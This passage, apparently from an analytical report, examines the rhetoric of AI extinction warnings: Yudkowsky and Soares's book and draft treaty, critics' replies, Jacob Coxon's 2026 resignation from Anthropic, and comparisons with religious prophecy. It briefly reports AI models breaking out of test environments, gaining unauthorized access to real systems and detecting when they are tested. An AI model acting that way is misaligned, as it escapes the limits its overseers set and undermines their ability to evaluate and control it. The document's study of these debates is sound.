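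The title is an "if-will" construction, with "dies" even more abrupt than "will die". As with the 3.6-degree threshold for Greenland's ice, the frame depends on whether readers think people can avoid the condition. Two readers could accept all the book's claims about machines and still respond in opposite ways if only one of them thinks governments can stop an arms race. Moving a reader from the tragic frame to the comic one therefore requires an argument about politics, not just about AI.

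The title's wording makes the political argument harder, because "anyone" can cause the disaster and it takes nearly everyone to prevent it. Suppose ten developers could build a superintelligence, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding back, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Real developers also watch each other, and one that goes ahead gives the others a reason to follow. On these assumptions, one company's restraint accomplishes little, though choice still matters, mainly when it is made by a group large enough to bind everyone.

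The full claim allows a second way to avoid catastrophe, which the title omits. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that doing so would take preparation and new scientific insights. A reader who knows only the title would think the book ruled out superintelligence forever.

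Yudkowsky has not been hopeful about the condition. Two days after the article appeared, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his policy and that he expected everyone to die. According to Konstantinou, he puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent, and Soares puts them above 95 percent. If these are the overall odds that AI kills everyone, and not the odds once someone has built a superintelligence, Yudkowsky's figure leaves half a percent for every way of escaping doom, including a successful treaty.

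Some of Yudkowsky's notes come close to bearing witness to an end that nobody can change. But he also wrote that if many people woke up one day and decided they didn't want to die, a coalition of nuclear countries could act, "and maybe we wouldn't die". By 2025 he and Soares were writing that the situation "is not hopeless", a change of emphasis that doesn't require a change in their estimate.

### Where the guilt falls

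The AI in this story would kill without malice. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that "the AI does not love you, nor does it hate you", and that it could use your atoms for something else. Punishing such a machine would settle nothing. O'Leary's topos of evil still requires a speaker to explain where the harm comes from, so any blame has to fall on the people who would build the machine, the governments that let them, or the race between them.

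Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest account of the developers in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the book's website about why anyone would build something that would kill them too. Most of their answer is comic. Inventors have often harmed themselves through enthusiasm. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and mercury from his alchemical research made Isaac Newton ill. People also get used to danger. For more than two decades, anesthesiologists tolerated a death rate a hundred times higher than it needed to be, apparently because it was low compared with the rates for surgery. And the founders of bold new companies tend to overestimate their chances, since otherwise they wouldn't have founded them. They conclude, "This is all normal human behavior."

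Yudkowsky and Soares are charitable even to people who seem willing to see humanity replaced. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, once asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that both Sutton and Page are under the illusion that greater intelligence leads to greater goodness.

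The same essay is much harsher about how the companies handle risks they admit to. Structural engineers generally try to keep the chance of a serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, which is at least ten thousand times as high. The essay argues that building a bridge with those odds of killing one person would be "closer to a homicide than to normal engineering practice".

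Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse AI executives of hiding what they believe. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another page on the book's site, recalls that Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman was head of OpenAI when he addressed Congress in 2023, and he listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns but not that one. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* compares AI companies with Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, and with Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw that led to two fatal crashes. It calls even Anthropic reckless and accuses it of "routinely downplaying" its activities to lawmakers and the public.

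Schwarze defended melodrama for cases in which someone conceals a harm. The AI companies only partly fit that description. Altman and Amodei stated their fears in public, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares know about them. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can show that executives sometimes left those fears out when speaking to people with the power to regulate their companies.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats developers as mistaken about AI and culpable for taking the risk of building it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they warned Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei before he joined it. Someone who hears such a warning, puts the danger at 10 percent or more and goes ahead doesn't want the harm but knows it could happen. The ordinary word for this is "reckless", which the book uses often. Recklessness doesn't fit well into Burke's choice between vicious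 people and mistaken ones, because a reckless person can be both wrong about the odds and guilty of taking the risk.

This explains why the book is full of blame but has no scapegoat in Burke's sense. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it doesn't matter in the end how executives excuse their actions. On their account, removing one company's leaders would save nobody, since other companies would carry on.

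Much of the blame therefore falls on the race itself, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls a "reckless suicide race". "Suicide" is a poor fit, because most of the people who would die are not racing. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in TIME, writing that the dead would include "children who did not choose this". Unlike religious apocalypse, which offers such victims justice at the end, the catastrophe predicted here would redeem no one.

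Fatalism also helps keep the race going. Musk explained why he started an AI company by saying that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Yudkowsky described many researchers who expect a catastrophe, believe they can't stop it alone, and keep working. In these cases the tragic frame serves as an excuse for people building AI, and the book counts that excuse among the causes of the danger.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes governments little and mostly addresses them as rescuers. The draft treaty on the book's website is severe only toward a hypothetical country that stays outside the agreement and builds a superintelligence. It treats doing so as comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

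### An enforced halt

In TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the agreement's members should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he opposed using nuclear weapons first, and that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate with them.

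*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* works out what such a halt would involve. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and make countries report those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> in advance. Smaller runs would need no approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, where a new International Superintelligence Agency could inspect it. The draft borrows from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

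This gives governments plenty to do, and it may also appeal to people who reject the authors' certainty. MIRI's longer proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), addresses how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 percent. Under the terms in MIRI's *Summary*, members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders but would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to do so, which is milder than the TIME article. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book, though he said he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. His endorsement shows that a warning with a tragic end can win support from someone who doubts that end, although publishers choose which endorsements to print.

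Ordinary readers have much less to do. MIRI asks them to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a small march would send the wrong message. An undated count on the march page stood at 1,056, about 1 percent of the target. Like the treaty, the pledge doesn't require anyone to act until enough others have agreed to.

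Fear appeals were more persuasive when they offered both parts of efficacy, an action that people could take and reason to believe it would work. The book doesn't offer readers an action that clearly has both. They can easily sign a pledge, but it is hard to see how one signature would prevent extinction. A treaty might prevent it, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but only governments can make one. Foust and Murphy had the same problem with light bulbs. Yudkowsky and Soares could have proposed smaller policies that readers might see succeed, but they think those policies would fail to prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky wrote that if governments adopted his plan, he and his partner would tell each other that "a miracle happened". He is being honest about how much he is asking for, but this is likely to discourage some readers.

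Konstantinou thinks Yudkowsky and Soares make the halt sound easier than their own beliefs allow. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium, which inspectors can find and count. But AI systems keep getting more done with less computing power, and the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so someone might eventually build a superintelligence in a data center too small to notice. Preventing that could require surveillance of nearly everyone, and a person who is almost certain of extinction might accept it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this objection in the questions for *Chapter 13* on the book's website. They propose banning research as well as large clusters, so that nobody finds the more efficient methods, and they agree that monitoring can't last forever. They hope the delay, which may last decades, will give people time to find a way out, perhaps by making humans smarter.

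### Prophecy, fantasy or argument

Reviewers who engaged with the argument mostly attacked its certainty. Lawfare's reviewer found the prose persuasive but the thesis unproven, because it depends on three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, whether an AI with bad goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Konstantinou objected to the step from seeking some power to seeking all of it. Conquering the city would make it slightly easier for him to cross the street, he wrote, but he feels no need to do it. He still thought it would be a mistake to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares, and he took seriously the idea of stopping AI development for other reasons.

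Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint about uncertainty in their essay on the death race, where they point out that a rough estimate can be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic, and that engineers who can't calculate a risk should be more worried. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't support a claim that everyone will die. The case for a treaty needs only a serious chance of extinction, so the book's title claims more than it has to.

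Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables and a story about a fictional AI where readers would expect evidence. They have a stake in the matter, since they work at Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay begins by saying that critics accuse their work of threatening the world. Still, their title points to a real problem with leaving both the date and the path open. The book's claim would be refuted if people built a superintelligence with current methods and survived, but it is hard to name a lesser event that would clearly refute it.

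Other reviewers treated the book as a symptom. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, called it science fiction as much as polemic and said its real subject was death. He cited the literary critic Frank Kermode, who argued that people imagine apocalypses to give their lives the shape of a story, and he connected Yudkowsky's fear with the death of his nineteen-year-old brother in 2004. This may be a fair guess about motive, but a review can't establish it, and Yudkowsky could be right about AI even if grief shaped his fear. Watkins wrote that he couldn't say whether AI will one day kill everyone. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that talk of extinction mainly distracts people from the growing power of a few technology companies. He added that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement and that current models were "narrow", a description that AI progress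 made outdated within a year. Talk of extinction could distract people in this way even if the danger is real.

Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, made the comparison with prophecy in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He wrote that some believers find predictions of the end reassuring because they show how powerful God is. Stories of AI apocalypse can likewise make the technology look powerful, inevitable and worth investing in. Johnson noted that both kinds of prediction tend to include a condition under which some people will be spared, either that they are faithful or that engineers give AI human values. That condition about engineers fits developers who hope to build a safe superintelligence better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build one.

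Johnson also took up a comparison with Jonah, whose prediction of destruction made his listeners more devoted. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days and states no condition. The people repent and God spares the city, which makes Jonah furious. Anyone who issues a warning like this one should hope that people heed it and the disaster doesn't happen.

There is some evidence that Yudkowsky's earlier work helped the people he now wants to stop. Konstantinou recounts that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing him speak. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his colleague Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who invested $2.25 million in the company. Altman has joked that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. These stories concern a small circle of technologists, mostly years before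 the book, whereas general readers in 2025 were not in a position to found AI laboratories. The scientist Gary Marcus nevertheless warned in the *Times Literary Supplement* that Yudkowsky and his co-author were probably helping AI companies by "accidentally hyping their wares".

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the broader accusation of hype by saying that an executive's motives are no evidence of how a smart machine would behave. They write that people should examine the technology, not the press releases. They are right to separate the two questions, but their reply doesn't address Marcus's worry about the effect of a sincere warning.

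Others had advised Yudkowsky and Soares to talk about job losses or bioterrorism and leave out extinction. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* answers that audiences notice when someone is hiding a view, that policies against deepfakes wouldn't stop superintelligence, and that there may not be time to introduce the subject gradually. In Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Yudkowsky said that people have a long history of "not wanting to sound alarmist", and that someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded. Soares reports that frank conversations go better than cautious ones. At one dinner where guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI, an elected official said he was more afraid of AIs that improve themselves and kill everyone, perhaps within three years.

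Officials who agree to dine with Soares are not a representative sample of the public. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) introduces an interview with him by recalling the alarm of a few years earlier. According to the introduction, people had since begun using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world.

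## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the authority to warn

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, saying that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing toward AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

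Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI systems, added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted all three statements. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

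Coxon was much less eminent than some of the people who had warned before him, but he reached far more readers. His post had over 115 million views by the next day. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril", and about a million people saw it in two days. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better, because many Americans had turned against AI data centers by then. The news that summer had also been alarming. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as PBS recalled in its report on the resignation.

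The size of an audience is not evidence that a warning is true. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Some people suspected that somebody had arranged this cascade, but the newsletter Obsolete replied that if a campaign could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image.

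### A witness to what other people believe

Coxon claimed that his colleagues think AI could kill everyone, and his warning also implies that they may be right. He needed much less authority for the first claim. He had worked at both companies and heard people talk, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed his account by giving their own views. But four people are too few to show how common the fear is, and researchers who thought it was silly had less reason to join in. Marks's remark about senior employees is also an impression, and he gave no count.

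To judge whether AI could kill everyone, readers need to know why these researchers think so, which the post hardly explains. Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that it seemed reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. This is a clear example of the topos of authority, because the audience cannot inspect the evidence and has to decide whether to trust those who can.

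Weber's three kinds of authority fit Coxon poorly. He had no tradition behind him, no office that entitled him to speak for the industry, and no following before he posted. He did have an insider's access, which makes him resemble the seers of the oldest apocalypses, who also told the public about things hidden from it ("apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "uncovering"). Nobody could check what a seer reported, but outside researchers can test Coxon's claim to Axios that AI models can detect when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with them.

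Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, although reporters and politicians called him a whistleblower, which suggests that he had exposed hidden wrongdoing. He was worried about the future, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward and asked him to testify on October 5 as the city weighed a package of AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Lawmakers wanted evidence of misconduct, but Coxon could mostly tell them what his colleagues feared.

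The post is mixed by the markers that Foust and Murphy used on climate articles. It says "could", which leaves the outcome open, as in a comic frame, but it also uses "gambling" to accuse the companies of recklessness. This coding was done for this report, as was the coding of the Yudkowsky and Soares texts. The post is weakest on efficacy. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained that it left the public anxious without saying what anyone was supposed to do.

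Coxon's boldest claim was that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". A journalist objected in Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* that dangerous human activities include a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal, and the burning of fossil fuels. Coxon's claim is plausible if Hubinger's 10 percent figure is about right, but to someone who doubts that figure, it sounds like he is exaggerating the importance of his own field.

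### Hundreds of names under one sentence

Three years earlier, people warning about AI had appealed to collective expertise. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers, academics and investors signed it, as did the heads of the major AI companies.

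The sentence gives no date, names no villain, doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, and asks for no particular policy. Researchers who put the risk at 1 percent and at 90 percent can both sign it. Its persuasive force comes from the list of names, which could be long because the sentence was so short and any reason the organizers added would have given some signatory something to object to.

The signatures are stronger evidence if the signatories reached their views independently. If 300 people each study a bridge and separately decide that it is unsafe, that is much better evidence than if one person studies it and the others trust her. AI researchers are somewhere in between, because they run different experiments but read the same books and work for the same few companies. Someone can also know a great deal about training a language model without knowing much about wars, treaties or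 how institutions respond to disasters, all of which affect the chance of extinction.

Later appeals made more specific requests. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts the letter among at least four notable warnings or departures before Coxon's. Asking for help with something no company could easily do alone fits the comic frame better than only stating the danger.

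Some of the fear concerned systems that already existed. Employees signed the July letter after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, and Coxon told Axios that recent cyber incidents at AI companies had made the danger evident. PBS reported that, after the summer's breakouts, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Outsiders still had to take the companies' word for much of this, but a claim about a model's behavior in a test is much easier to check than a claim about the end of the decade, because the company can show the test results to an inspector.

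### Giving up the shares

Coxon's resignation cost him money, because he left Anthropic after four months and employees there must stay for six before they own their shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers had left AI companies over safety, but they had worked there for years and presumably owned their stock.

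A sacrifice persuades because an insincere person is less likely to make it. Someone who talked about extinction to raise the price of his shares would probably not resign two months before receiving them. Still, Coxon's resignation doesn't prove that he was sincere. He still owned shares in OpenAI, although saying publicly that OpenAI is gambling with everyone's lives would be unlikely to raise their value. A resignation can also bring attention, which some people value more than money.

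Even a complete sacrifice would show only that the speaker believes the warning. Martyrs (from the Greek word for "witness") have died for religions that contradict one another, and Miller's followers sincerely believed the October 22 prediction. Coxon's loss removes one reason to disbelieve him. It probably did not make his post spread, since the post already had over 115 million views when Axios reported what he had given up. Leike had also resigned, but his resignation reached a far smaller audience.

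Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and his statement has a different sort of credibility. People tend to believe admissions that embarrass the speaker, such as a safety researcher's admission that his company has no plan. The computer scientist Cal Newport was not inclined to give him credit for this. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that he found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation. Newport's title presents a warning as a threat, and it can be read as both because the man estimating the danger works for one of the companies creating it. Such candor makes an estimate more believable but also makes listeners angrier with the person who gives it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call developers reckless for knowing the danger and continuing their work.

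### Visionaries

People listen to the visionary because they think this person sees further than others do, not because of numbers or sacrifice. Kirby's (2019) master's thesis in communication at Wake Forest University, *Expertise, Ethos, and Ethics*, compares two such speakers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. Bostrom demonstrates technical knowledge before introducing his ethical argument, and Kirby judged that he did not connect very well with a lay audience. Musk relies on a devoted following and on ethos, the credibility that speakers gain from their character. He argues in enthymemes, which leave a premise for the audience to supply, and his celebrity substitutes for expertise he lacks. Kirby concluded that Musk's approach worked better.

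That may be so, but comparing two men cannot separate the effect of technique from that of fame. Musk was already world-famous and might have drawn a larger audience than Bostrom even with Bostrom's arguments. Coxon is also an awkward case for the thesis, because he had neither Bostrom's books nor Musk's fans, yet in two days he had reached more people than most celebrities ever do with a single post.

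The media scholar Lagerkvist, the biblical scholar Scheuer and the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *Prophetic memory* that public figures who speak about AI draw their power from patterns of speech that Western audiences inherited from the Hebrew Bible. A prophet appears in a time of crisis, sees what others cannot, announces doom, and offers a way through. They call this pattern prophetic memory, and they find it in Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sam Altman, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others. Neither the speakers nor the audience need to be aware of it.

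The closest parallel Lagerkvist and colleagues offer is between Harari and Jeremiah. Harari has written that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness", and Jeremiah looked "to the heavens, and they had no light". Both reverse the opening of Genesis, in which God creates light, and a reader who grew up with Genesis may well feel the force of that without knowing why. Lagerkvist and colleagues also point out that a prophet of doom was a reassuring sign in Israel, since God would not have bothered to send one if it were too late. This resembles Brummett's claim that a forecast of ruin can comfort people.

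Other parallels are much looser. In a 2022 interview about business opportunities, Altman predicted that "we'll see in the coming years" a serious challenge to Google's search engine. Lagerkvist and colleagues link this phrase to the Hebrew words for a prophet that derive from verbs of seeing. They concede that it may sound commonplace but argue that the speaker's identity is what matters. If so, the authority comes from Altman's job, and the biblical pattern adds little. In the same interview he correctly predicted that language models would add to human knowledge, but a chief executive's forecast about his own product is not obviously comparable to Jeremiah's prophecy.

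Harari denies being a prophet, and Lagerkvist and colleagues count the denial as prophetic too, because the biblical prophet Amos said, "I am no prophet nor a prophet's son". If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both confirm the theory, it is hard to think of anything a speaker could say that would count against the theory.

Lagerkvist and colleagues' method makes this problem worse. They began with people the international press covered widely in 2023, followed leads from there, and searched for texts that joined AI with words like "apocalypse" and "end times". They then chose passages that displayed the rhetoric they wanted to examine. They say they did not aim to be comprehensive. Foust and Murphy had the same difficulty when they searched for climate articles containing "catastrophe". Passages chosen this way can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is among people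 who talk about AI or whether it persuades anyone.

They also describe these figures as messengers of the AI industry. That suits Altman but hardly suits Yudkowsky, who can sound like Altman but wants governments to shut down the industry's largest computers.

Lagerkvist and colleagues mention the most important difference between prophets and AI researchers, then play it down. The biblical prophets spoke for God, whereas the AI figures rely on knowledge they gained through study and practice, which the article treats as an external source "in a manner of speaking". Another researcher can repeat an experiment and get a different result, which was impossible with Jeremiah's vision.

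The comparison is useful for understanding the audience. Lagerkvist and colleagues point out that interviewers ask these people for prophecies, which puts even reluctant speakers in the role of prophet. Something like this happened the day after Coxon's post, when Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight*. He said that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The science writer Philip Ball describes the exchange in an essay for *Prospect*. If a bank's economist put the chance of a crash at 10 percent, a reporter would normally ask how he got the number.

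### Whether the warnings are marketing

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball attacks the authority of all these speakers. He argues that the technology companies have spent years presenting themselves as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. Politicians and journalists have few ways to challenge scientists, he says, so they accept that the people who make AI must know best whether it is dangerous. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage of Coxon and Hubinger.

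Other critics argue that the warnings serve a financial purpose. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", arguing that people talk up AI's dangers to hype its power and attract investment or research funding. Religion News Service quotes this line and a similar point by the science writer Adam Becker, who says that those who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who predict that it will solve every problem. A developer who warned that its own product was dangerous would probably deter buyers, but the warning would also suggest that the product was powerful.

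The charge became more plausible within days of Coxon's post, when Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked why three billionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. She pointed out that the same people are likely to profit from both AI and investment in AI safety. She did not claim to know what the executives really believe. Her main complaint was that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

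The critics make at least two accusations. One is that the warners are insincere, and the evidence is mostly that they keep building AI. Lagerkvist and colleagues quote a CNN journalist, Catherine Thorbecke, who noticed in 2023 that executives were warning of extinction while racing to put AI into products for billions of people. This behavior looks odd, but people who believe that somebody will build the technology anyway can convince themselves that they should be the ones to do it, as Musk did.

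Several facts count against insincerity. Coxon gave up his shares. He reported that executives sound more worried in private than in public, whereas a marketing campaign would require the reverse, and Marks's remark about senior staff is consistent with his account. Axios had talked with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Altman left extinction out of his list when he spoke to Congress. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which is not what a sales pitch would aim for, though share prices move for many reasons and a few days prove little.

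The other accusation is that the warnings serve the AI industry, whatever the speakers believe. This is harder to refute and may be partly right. Lagerkvist and colleagues write that apocalyptic stories seem to attract investment to AI. Investment has grown since 2023, but the models have also improved enormously, which would attract investors by itself. Warnings might also lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. But a warning can be true even if the speaker profits from it, as when a locksmith warns about burglars. A listener who knows about the speaker's interest should look for independent evidence rather than assume there is no danger.

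Ball's complaint about expertise holds up better than the complaint about motives, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Hubinger offered his 10 percent as a personal estimate, without a calculation. Hinton's agreement adds less than it seems to, since he too has long given such estimates without a formal method. Journalists should have asked both men what the number was based on, and asked people outside the industry as well. Ball writes that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities. An argument about framing can show that the public has heard from too few kinds of expert, but it cannot by itself support the claim in his title that AI will not kill us, because that depends on the probabilities.

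### The end has been predicted before

An older reply to the warners concerns their predecessors rather than their motives. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), published seven weeks after Coxon's resignation, makes it in a subheading: "Dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance." As an argument against Coxon, this assumes that the earlier predictions were wrong. Many of them were, but asbestos was also an advance, and the people who called it dangerous were right. It harmed residents of Libby, Montana.

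*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, presents the most developed form of the argument. Thelot starts with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious, and describes six stages that such predictions share. First, people are unhappy with a corrupt world. Second, a prophet announces a great upheaval. Third, there is a period of suffering, and fourth, a crisis that threatens humanity's survival. Fifth, a divine or other saving power intervenes, and sixth, the survivors enter a utopia.

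Thelot finds all six stages in talk about AI. In this story, human bodies and minds are imperfect, and prophets announce that AI will free people from them. Mass unemployment and social upheaval come first. A superintelligence with the wrong goals then threatens to destroy everyone, until a few researchers learn to control it and an age of abundance begins. Because this story resembles the old ones so closely, Thelot concludes that policymakers should give the warnings less weight. On this view, the warnings are more interesting for the ancient anxieties they reveal.

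One objection is that no single group believes the whole story. Optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil promise freedom from the body and a final utopia. People like Yudkowsky and Soares warn of extinction, and think that today's researchers cannot control a superintelligence and should not try to build one. Thelot writes that the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Coxon's post contains a prophecy and a crisis, as any warning of a large disaster would, but no paradise or savior.

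A true warning can match most of the template, so the template is no use for deciding which warnings to ignore. Thelot's example of a saving intervention in a secular story is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers did find an asteroid on course for the Earth, they would announce a cataclysm, people would panic, humanity's survival would be at stake, and everyone would hope that experts could divert it.

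Past false warnings make a new warning weaker evidence of danger, but they don't make the danger itself less likely. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, people reasonably stop running outside, though a fire is as likely as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person puts the chance of a real danger at 10 percent before hearing any warning, and that warnings appear in 90 percent of cases where the danger is real. If warnings also appear in 6 percent of cases where it isn't, hearing one should raise the estimate to about 63 percent. If they appear in 60 percent of such cases, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. A warning should lower the estimate below 10 percent only if people warn less often when the danger is real than when it isn't.

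The history of failed prophecy is a decent reason to give little weight to the mere fact that Coxon and his colleagues are afraid, but it has no bearing on anything they can demonstrate, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. That history isn't enough to support Thelot's conclusion, which would have policymakers set the warnings aside without looking at the evidence for them.

The bare count of failures doesn't justify that either. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance that something will happen after a run of failures. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. For 200 failed predictions, that is 1 in 202, or about half a percent. The rule starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, which favors the predictions, and a skeptic may reasonably start much lower. Still,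 half a percent is about 500 times the chance of serious failure that structural engineers accept over fifty years, and a chance that high of everyone dying would be important for policy.

The calculation also counts Coxon's warning as another entry on the same list, although the entries differ in kind. Miller, for example, took his date from the Book of Daniel. It would be fairer to compare Coxon's warning with other predictions about AI by people who build it, some of which have also failed. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That failure should count against Coxon more than Miller's does, because the engineer was the same kind of person with the same kind of evidence. But insiders have also erred in the other direction. Hinton used to think that general AI was decades away, and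 he shortened his estimate in 2023 after seeing how capable the new models were.

A list of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Smaller catastrophes leave survivors and records, so a skeptic would do better to ask how often experts have correctly foreseen wars, epidemics and famines.

Thelot's remark about ancient anxieties concerns the origin of a belief. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the ring shape of the benzene molecule, which is correct, after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. If Lagerkvist and colleagues are right that AI researchers unknowingly echo Jeremiah, this explains the researchers' style and perhaps their popularity. An origin does matter when a belief has no other support. Someone who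 feared AI solely because the Book of Revelation had frightened him as a child would have no reason to go on fearing it. Hinton had presumably heard of Revelation long before he changed his mind in 2023, which suggests that more than childhood influence was involved in his case.

O'Leary, who described the form that these warnings share, thought that people might use the resemblance to dismiss real threats. His caution counters a bad argument against warners but doesn't support their claims. A warner who takes mockery as a sign that he is right makes Thelot's mistake in reverse, because many people whom the public ignored were wrong.

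Lagerkvist and colleagues mention a simpler test from the Hebrew Bible at the end of their article. A prophet is false if he speaks for the wrong god, speaks without God's commission, or makes predictions that don't come true. The last criterion works poorly for extinction warnings, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one. By the same criterion, Jonah would be a false prophet, even though his prediction failed because Nineveh listened to him. Coxon's warning is even harder to test because he wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, so if people are still alive in January 2031, that won't show he was wrong.

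## AI 2027 and the problem of dates

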